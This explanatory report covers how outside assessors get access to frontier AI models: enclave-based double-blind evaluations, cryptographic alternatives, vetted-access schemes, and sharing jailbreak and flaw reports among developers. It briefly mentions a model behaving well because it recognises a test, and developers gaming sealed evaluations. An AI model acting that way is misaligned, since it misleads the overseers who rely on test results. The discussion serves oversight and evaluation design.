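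Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the security risks of each kind of access. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Queries had one of the lowest overall risks, although the risk of jailbreaks was still high. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long, which have little to do with AI, make almost every kind of access more dangerous.

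A developer can allow deep study of a model without releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which assessors can run any analysis through an API but cannot copy the weights. The developer would still have to check the results, because some, such as weights multiplied by activations, could let an assessor reconstruct the weights.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, recommended research APIs with more modest features, including probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and stable versions, so that an update does not ruin a study halfway through. They found that outputs alone were enough for many evaluations of the time, but the researchers they interviewed thought future evaluations would need more than that.

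### A test inside a sealed processor

An ordinary API protects the weights, but the developer receives the test questions in plain text. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report that Google used to rely on contracts and a rule against logging. Developers can break such promises by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

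A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, can protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it is running. Even the company that owns the computer cannot read what is inside. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, a test runs as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The assessor prepares the questions and the scoring code. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a mock version to practise on.
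2. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special rights.
3. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these hashes with a key derived from secrets built in at the factory. The signed document is an attestation.
4. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also supplies a fresh random number for the attestation to include, so nobody can pass off an old one as new.
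5. Both parties upload their material through encrypted connections and review each other's code. Either may hide sensitive parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that these call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose, or to both. It then shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

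The agreement on what the assessor's code may return is as important as the encryption. If the code could return anything, it could send out the model's weights disguised as a long string of results.

An attestation lists hashes of the software and proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software. This is useful only if the parties know what the software does. Ideally, anyone can rebuild it from public source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise, the attestation proves only that some fixed program ran.

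The proof also depends on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection, but this assumes the chip has no flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing. Manufacturers can fix known flaws, and a careful assessor can refuse to use a chip with outdated firmware.

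### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Much of the practical work comes from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software through which the parties submit and approve code. OpenMined first partnered with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became UK AISI. In 2024 it ran a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

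The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. The test was tiny and involved nothing confidential, so a real one would presumably take longer.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge, using Amazon's enclaves and an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language. The enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU) and had little memory, so the researchers had to compress the model. The table compares the enclave with the same kind of compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

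| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.) Most of the difference is because the enclave had no GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. Even at the prototype's prices, a test that produced a million tokens would cost only $58. The delay is a bigger problem, because the test would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes.

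In August 2026 Google announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that the public could already use, ran in an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. One set of questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These questions, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in the local context.

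According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the assessors could not see the weights. The assessors still had to trust Google a good deal. Google found it too difficult to rebuild its model software from public components, so the assessors could not inspect all the code that handled their questions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google also owned the cloud, and Google services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code.

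The pilot therefore offers good protection against accidental leaks, such as questions that end up in a log and later in a training set. It would offer much less against a developer determined to cheat. Accidents are probably the more common problem, so the protection is still useful. But everyone who reported on the pilot had taken part in it, and the paper's first author works for both Google and OpenMined. There would be better evidence if independent security researchers attacked the system.

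Model size is the other obstacle. The largest models need many GPUs, and the timing of communication between them could reveal information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that these methods need to become much more efficient before they are practical for frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of a GPU enclave below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which sells the chips. They see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as the 2024 pilot had suggested. NIST has begun working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft, and plans to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

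### Replacing trust in the chip with mathematics

Cryptographers have two methods that do not depend on a sealed processor. The first, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Before a test, the developer would publish a hash of its weights. For each question, it would return the model's answer and a proof that the hashed weights produced it. The assessor could check the proof without seeing the weights, so the developer could not secretly substitute a better-behaved model. But the developer would still run the model itself and see every question.

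Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every step of the model's arithmetic. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. If a method is a thousand times slower, a one-hour test takes about six weeks.

Secure multi-party computation can hide both sides' secrets. Suppose three laboratories want to know how many security incidents they had in total without revealing their individual numbers. A laboratory with 7 incidents splits that number into three random-looking pieces, such as 20, −18 and 5, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two laboratories do the same. Each then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and no laboratory has learned another's number.

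A developer and an assessor could in principle run a model on secret questions in a similar way. Adding hidden numbers is easy, as in the example, but multiplying two of them normally requires the parties to exchange messages, and a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token. Multi-party computation is therefore much better suited to combining a few figures than to running a large language model. The pilots used enclaves to get a similar result, but this requires trusting the chip.

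### What a valid proof leaves open

A developer could pass a sealed test with one model and then offer customers another. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to prevent this. The enclave publishes a record of the test, including the model's hash, in a public log. When a customer sends a prompt, a second enclave checks that it has loaded a model with the same hash, and returns the model's answer with an attestation.

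This protects only customers whose requests go through such an enclave. Copies that run on ordinary servers or that the developer's staff use internally come with no proof. The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and then offer the full one. The attestation shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and in the Cambridge tests the compressed model did slightly worse. If compression also weakened a dangerous ability, the test would make the full model look safer than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions another possible method, querying the public model to detect large changes to its weights, but researchers don't yet know the limits of this technique.

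An attestation also cannot show that the test was a good one. It would be just as valid if the test had ten easy questions instead of ten thousand hard ones, or if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. It does not show what other tests were run, either. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that privately tried 27 versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best result. Enclaves could have certified all 27 scores without revealing that the laboratory had published only the best one. A public log would reveal this only if the developer had to record every run.

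### Laptops, locked rooms and deleted records

Other industries protect secrets during inspections in simpler ways. Casper and colleagues suggest that assessors study the weights in a secure room at the developer's offices, and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and records of who opened which file. METR's staff at Anthropic use company laptops. The table compares these methods with the more technical ones.

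| Method | Can the assessor copy the weights? | Can the developer see the questions? | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with deletion of test records | No | Yes, at least briefly | The developer's promise to delete them |
| Secure room or company laptop | Not easily | Usually, since it controls the machines | The assessor's discretion and the developer's restraint |
| Enclave | No | No | The chip's maker and the software inside |
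| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | The mathematics and the published hash |
| Multi-party computation | No | No | The mathematics, and that the parties follow the rules |

For a fixed set of secret questions, an enclave is better than a promise to delete records, because the assessor cannot check that the developer deleted everything. SecureBio, which already withholds the answers to its private tests from developers, would be an obvious user. However, a developer that sees neither the questions nor the answers cannot point out a flawed question, and it cannot fix a fault in its model until the assessor describes it.

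The room or the laptop is better for an open-ended investigation because an assessor who notices something odd can look at it immediately. An enclave returns only what both sides approved in advance. Participants in the 2024 pilot took about 27 minutes to agree on one trivial program. At that rate, getting approval to follow up 50 leads would take more than 22 hours.

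## Approving researchers and users once for several models

A developer with 40 partners and six new models a year would need 240 negotiations annually if it negotiated with each partner over each model, as happened with GPT-2. It would need only 40 if it approved each partner once to use all its models. Solaiman and colleagues suggested this approach and pointed to genomics, where researchers already had procedures for sharing sensitive data.

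Early approval would also leave more time for testing. Most assessors get three weeks or less with a model before its release, which is too short for them to spend part of it waiting for permission.

### One application from start to finish

A genome can reveal who someone is and which diseases they may develop, so databases restrict who may study it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) handles many access requests through its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) and describes the procedure in *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*.

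Suppose a professor of cardiology wants to use genomes from a heart study. She may apply because she is a permanent senior employee who supervises staff. Her doctoral students and postdocs may not apply, but they can work on the data under her supervision. She describes her project and names her university's IT director. The system then sends the request to the university's signing official, who can legally bind the university. By co-signing, the official makes the university, as well as the professor, responsible for protecting the data.

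The request then goes to a data access committee of federal employees, which mainly checks whether the project fits the limits on how the data may be used. If the participants agreed only to research on heart disease, the professor cannot use their genomes to study schizophrenia. Many rejections have more routine causes, such as an inadequate letter from an ethics board or a collaborator who works at a different institution.

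If the committee approves, the researcher gets access for one year and must then report on her progress and either renew or close the project. Under the data use agreement, she has to report any violation within 24 hours. If she moves to another university, she must apply again from there.

Although the process is standardised, the committee approves only a particular project to use particular data. One approval can cover many datasets if the same restrictions apply to all of them. For example, NHGRI, the genome institute within NIH, describes a collection of 96 datasets that a researcher can access with a single request, because the participants in all 96 had agreed to general research use.

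### How long approval takes

*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) surveyed 80 people who had obtained data from dbGaP. For their first application, 37.5% had waited less than three months and another 37.5% had waited three to four months. People who had applied more than once reported similar waits for their latest application, so a good record apparently did not speed up approval. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) reports waits of two to three months for a simple application and up to six months for a complicated one. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture of isoform variation* (2025) reports that approval for its data, which came from three large health studies, took three to nine weeks.

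Committees vary widely in how quickly they decide and how many requests they receive. One researcher complained to NIH that several committees decided within three business days while the cancer institute's took two months. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of committee members, found that 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month and that the work was not explicitly part of the job description for 71% of members.

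Standard contracts remove only some of the delay. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* describes a single point of access to data from 42 groups of research participants. The organisations behind 38 of them accept the portal's standard legal agreement. Researchers typically get access to data already on the portal within 24 hours of completing the agreement, but each group's own committee still has to approve the project, which takes a median of 28 days.

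Even 28 days would use up most of the testing period for GPT-5.6, which had one of the longest on record. So for AI models, the slow part of the decision has to be finished before the model is ready.

### Passports and visas

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, has designed a digital passport that carries a researcher's credentials from one database to another. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* explains that the passport consists of "visas", each recording one fact about the researcher. *FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy* lists five types of visa, which cover the person's employer and role, their status as a researcher, the terms they have accepted, the restricted datasets they may use, and their accounts elsewhere.

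Databases that use the standard can sort data into three tiers. Anyone can use open data. For registered access, a confirmed identity and researcher status may be enough, so one check can give a researcher access to many datasets. Controlled access also requires a committee's permission, which the passport carries to wherever the data is stored.

NIH doesn't consider registration sufficient for its most sensitive data. Under a policy it proposed in December 2025, a database would count as controlled access only if it also reviewed each request in advance, verified the applicant's identity, and met security standards (NIH, 2025).

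A similar passport could work for AI assessors. A university could confirm that a researcher works there, an assessors' association could confirm their training in handling dangerous results, and each developer could add a visa for a particular model and depth of access. Only the developer's visa would need a new decision for each model. Developers would first have to agree whose visas to trust, which may be harder than building the software.

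### Approved researchers who broke the rules

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports that by July 2018 the agency had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations, or about one for every 1,100 approvals. Some were the agency's own mistakes, including a software bug that recorded a refusal as an approval. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes at least seven cases in which researchers went beyond their approved project. NIH suspended their access for three or six months.

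The true rate may be higher, because someone who broke the rules and kept quiet would probably have escaped notice. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2025 that NIH had learned of later violations from progress reports, confessions and whistleblowers, and had no procedures for monitoring researchers comprehensively.

A far more serious breach came to light in April 2026 at UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. Three listings on a Chinese shopping site offered some of this data for sale, without names or addresses. UK Biobank (2026) traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

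The researchers worked on a cloud platform that restricted downloads of volunteers' data but let researchers export their results. Nobody checked whether those results contained the data itself. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It banned the investigators and institutions involved and closed the platform until it could check what researchers exported. It must also deal with copies that researchers downloaded before 2024, when downloading was normal. The Next Web reported that a separate investigation in March had found that the data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a code-sharing site.

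Checking a researcher's credentials once does little good if a colleague can borrow the password. Whoever runs the system also has to know who uses it each day and what they take out of it.

### How a model differs from a dataset

AI developers could copy several features of the genomic system: the institution's signature, standard terms, approval that expires after a year, and suspensions that fit the offence. It would be riskier to copy the assumption that a committee can list the acceptable uses in advance.

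The main danger of a genomic dataset is that it exposes the people in it. The committee understands that danger fairly well when it meets, and the participants' consent limits how the data can be used. A model, however, can help its user do things that nobody foresaw when approving the application. For example, a security team approved to look for flaws in its own hospital's network could use the same model to attack another hospital.

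The next model may also have abilities that the last one lacked. Giving a partner every future model "under the same terms" made sense when the models were successive sizes of GPT-2, but it would be reckless if the new model, unlike the old one, could design a pathogen. A developer could reasonably reuse its checks on a partner's identity, institution and security, and ask again about the intended use whenever a new model's dangerous abilities are substantially greater.

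Access to a hosted model is easier to revoke than access to a data file, because the developer can cut the user off. NIH can tell a researcher to destroy a file but cannot be certain that no copy remains.

A developer that chooses its own assessors also has a conflict of interest, because their findings could embarrass it. NIH mostly lacks this conflict, since a study of, for example, heart disease will seldom reflect badly on NIH.

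### Vetted researchers under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this conflict by giving the decision to a regulator. Article 40 lets researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator vets the researchers and then requests the data on their behalf. The Irish regulator handles most cases because most of the companies have their European base in Ireland.

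*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven criteria for researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and ask only for what they need. They must also study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, and publish their results free of charge.

"Vetted researcher" status covers only the project in the application, and a researcher studying several platforms must apply separately for each.

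In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026, having failed five of the seven criteria. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they could not prove even their status as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They concluded that an application amounts to a legal procedure for the whole institution, and that researchers should involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

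Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Ten months without an approval is a poor start, even though some delay is natural in a new system.

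Leaving the decision to companies has hardly worked better. For data that is already public, Article 40 lets the platforms judge applications themselves. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) reported in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the social network X accepted only 4.7% of requests. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last*, described applicants facing round after round of follow-up questions. The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and X promised in July 2026 to reform its vetting. In February 2026, a Berlin court had ordered X to give one non-profit, Democracy Reporting International, the access it wanted. An assessor who relies on a developer's goodwill for access to a model has no comparable legal right.

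AI companies are starting to come under the same rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Researchers should then be able to request OpenAI's data on, for example, how ChatGPT affects elections. But Article 40 covers only designated services, and a service is designated because many people already use it, so the article is unlikely to help anyone test a model before release.

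### Models for approved organisations only

Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes come closer to what OpenAI proposed in 2019. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and the non-profit Linux Foundation, according to R&D World. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

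Anthropic's current restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply to a single Cyber Verification Program for access to advanced abilities in Mythos 5.2, three other models and future ones. Anthropic does not specify whether an approved team must reapply when a new model appears. Life scientists have a separate programme, which makes sense, because skill at defending networks is no evidence that someone can be trusted with a virus.

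Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. This provides some of the oversight that UK Biobank lacked, but keeping the data is awkward for customers with confidential material. Anthropic plans a system that would monitor data in the customer's own storage.

For its biology programme, OpenAI similarly requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and information about the intended use. A related programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

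| Scheme | Who decides | What one approval covers | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP | Government data access committees | One project and the datasets it requested, for a year | 42,292 approvals by July 2018 |
| Article 40, non-public data | National regulator | One project on one platform | 49 applications by May 2026; no approvals by mid-September |
| Article 40, public data from X | X | Public data for eligible research | 4.7% of requests accepted |
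| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5 | About 150 organisations added to the first group |

In the restricted releases, developers approve customers rather than critics. A bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software has no particular reason to investigate Anthropic, and its approval gives it no special right to publish what it notices. These programmes therefore make a dangerous tool safer to distribute but add little to independent assessment of its risks.

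Approved users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. When US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June 2026, its approved partners lost access too. With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored the model for some US organisations. A foreign hospital that relied on the model would have had good reason to keep another supplier.

### Who cannot get approval

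Most of these schemes favour large, established institutions. dbGaP requires applicants to have permanent employment and a signing official, and Article 40 requires affiliation with a research organisation for access to non-public data. Independent researchers cannot meet these requirements, however skilled they are.

Institutions also have to pay for security. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) announced that the US university had paused access to dbGaP and similar databases while it introduced 110 new security controls. If an American medical school struggles to comply, a small college or an institute in a poor country may never be able to. Hosted access would help because users would not need their own secure servers to store the data or the model.

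Some schemes exclude whole countries. NIH's *Implementation Update* says that since 4 April 2025 NIH has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled data. The UK Biobank breach will probably make such bans more popular. But a ban also shuts out honest researchers, and people in every country share passwords. Article 40 is more open. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers anywhere can in principle qualify, as long as they study risks in the EU.

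Anthropic has tried to reach smaller organisations without vetting each one. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific product, such as a software patch, and cannot instruct the model directly. Security companies can then build Mythos into their tools, and a small hospital can use the patches without applying for access to the model. This is a sensible way to spread the benefits, but it doesn't help researchers who want to study the model itself.

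Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and separate credits for research on rare diseases. The rare-disease credits have supported the Violet Research Institute, a small non-profit, but Anthropic limits them to generally available models. These credits make AI cheaper for small institutions but do not give them access to the restricted versions.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral release board that would take over selection from the developer. The board could also bring in a wider range of uses than the developer would think to test. Advice to applicants could prevent some refusals over paperwork, and GESIS already advises researchers on their Article 40 applications.

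Developers could also adopt dbGaP's arrangement for students, who work under a professor's approval. A university or an established assessor could sponsor an independent researcher and accept responsibility for their conduct. Each sponsored person would need their own named account, because one of the people who took data from UK Biobank was a postgraduate using a colleague's login.

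## Sharing warnings and findings between organisations

An assessor who gets past one developer's safeguards has often found a weakness that other developers share, because they build similar models in similar ways. But contracts between developers and assessors usually stop the assessor from telling anyone else. OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 called for communication channels between organisations, and developers and governments have since built a few. These channels can help fixes spread and reduce the risk that developers who make release decisions separately will release too many harmful models, even if they all mean well.

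### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers have each trained a similar model and must decide whether to publish its weights. All five want only what is best for the world. Publication would do harm, with a true value of −1 on a scale where zero is neutral, but nobody knows this. Each developer makes its own estimate, which equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer publishes if its estimate is above zero.

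Each developer publishes by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. Once one developer publishes the weights, anybody can copy them, so they stay private only if all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one developer publishes.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem. The developers' estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, so with ten developers the chance of a mistake rises to 82%. The paper's examples include Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have brought rabbits to Australia. He did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

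If the five developers share their estimates and act on the average, the errors largely cancel out. The average has a standard deviation of 0.45 (1 divided by the square root of 5), and the chance that it is above zero is about 1%. A majority vote, in which each developer says only yes or no, does nearly as well, at about 3%.

Something similar happened with GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI noted that several groups could build a full-size version but that none had published one. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator, which it said matched the sizes already public. Later that month Vanya Cohen and a colleague published their full-size copy of GPT-2. GPT-2 proved harmless, so their release did no damage, but it made the other groups' restraint pointless.

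Developers can also correct for the curse without talking to each other, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. If the true value is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that each of two developers should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. In the example above, a threshold of 1 would cut the chance that at least one of four publishes from 50% to 9%. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore argues that the curse does not afflict all agents. That is true in theory, but a developer has to know how many others face the same choice and how unreliable their estimates are, and rivals keep this secret.

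### When pooling fails

The 1% figure depends on assumptions that real developers don't meet. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | At least one publishes when deciding separately | Mistaken release when acting on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 58% | 1% |
| Half of the variance in each developer's error is common to all five | 41% | 10% |
| Each developer also gains 0.5 from publishing | 84% | 13% |
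| One developer overstates its estimate by 5 | 58% | 50% |

Developers are likely to make the same errors because they use many of the same benchmarks and read the same research. If five developers all rely on a test that their models have learned to recognise, comparing results will only make them more confident in the wrong answer. Bringing in an assessor who uses a different method would help more than adding a sixth developer who uses the same one.

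The developers' aims also differ from those in the model, since a release brings money and prestige. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to inflate its estimate, and one that is behind could exaggerate the danger to make its rivals wait. Voting limits the damage, because a liar has only one vote. If one of the five developers always votes to publish, the chance of a mistaken release is 12%, compared with 50% when the liar can distort an average.

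Giving every participant a veto would replace a bias towards publishing with a bias against it. If publication were beneficial, with a value of +1, at least one of five developers would wrongly block it 58% of the time.

Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse needs correcting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. But the objection is weaker for releasing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse, than for giving a warning, as Ellsberg did. A norm that discourages developers from publishing dangerous models should not also discourage their employees from reporting them.

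### Information that makes a race more dangerous

Sharing can backfire if it reveals which competitor is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this with teams that each have some level of capability and choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

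Suppose two teams each value only their own safe victory, and their capabilities may fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals the level of care it took, also measured from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best by choosing a care level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which averages one third, so the average risk rises to 67%.

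In this simple case, the average risk rises by the same amount whether each team learns only its own capability or its rival's as well. Sharing this information with the rival mainly changes which races are dangerous. Two teams that learn they are equally capable will take almost no care, while a team that learns it is far ahead can take more care without losing its lead.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cited the same model in favour of collaboration, because hostility between teams also raises the risk. Both results are compatible with a rule that developers should tell each other about flaws and defences but not about their progress. The rule is hard to apply to a warning that a new AI model can help design a pathogen, because the warning reveals both a danger and the developer's progress.

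### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to access models without authorisation or to manipulate them, and information about who might be responsible. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to act autonomously or to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

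According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for a fixed list of purposes, such as testing models, repairing their own systems, detecting attacks and doing safety research. If OpenAI passed on a jailbreak, Google could train a classifier to block it, but presumably could not use what it had learned to plan a competing product. Such limits are hard to enforce because an engineer who learns what a rival's model can do will still know it when helping to plan their own company's products.

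The Forum has published no deadline for sharing information. The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious flaw may choose not to report it. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of the mechanism were public. The Forum has since published the categories and permitted uses of shared information, but not who receives a report or what recipients must do with it.

There is little public evidence of how well the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum said shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did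 not give the number of reports or repaired faults, or an example of a fault that one member fixed because another had warned it.

The most specific publicly known use of the Forum was to protect the companies' own property. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models by training other models on their answers. This may help safety, since a copy can lack the original's safeguards, but the companies also have the strongest commercial motive for this kind of sharing.

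The Forum's membership is a bigger limitation than its secrecy. xAI, the Chinese developers and the assessors are not members. In the worked example, if four developers pool their estimates and the fifth decides alone, the chance of a mistaken release is about 18%, compared with 1% if all five take part. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would help more than closer cooperation among its six current members.

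### Reporting a flaw to every affected developer

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the manufacturer privately, allow it time for a repair, and then publish. If many manufacturers have the same flaw, a coordinator can contact them all. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting this system to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), because a jailbreak for one developer's model often works on another's. Under their proposals, a report would travel roughly as follows:

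1. A researcher finds a flaw and describes it on a standard form, including the affected system, the steps needed to reproduce it and the harm it could cause.
2. The researcher sends the form to the developer or to a coordination centre. A safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith, protects the researcher.
3. The centre passes the report to the other developers whose models may have the flaw, and to companies whose products depend on those models.
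4. The developers try to reproduce the flaw and repair it.
5. The researcher publishes the finding once the affected companies have had time to respond.

A coordinator could have helped in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over the weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. If the coordinator had routinely sent each report to several developers, it could have checked before the restriction whether other models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

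A software company can often remove a flaw completely, but an AI developer may not be able to. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had blocked the earlier ones, and a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded. If a flaw cannot be fully fixed, publishing its details after a fixed period would mostly help attackers. The centre could instead disclose that the flaw exists and how severe it is, and share the method of exploiting it only with people who can build defences.

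No developer or coordinator appears to have published how many flaws it has reported to other AI developers, or how many of those flaws the recipients fixed.

### Reporting incidents to governments

The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing, in which members continuously exchange information, from incident reporting. A company sends an incident report to an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it.

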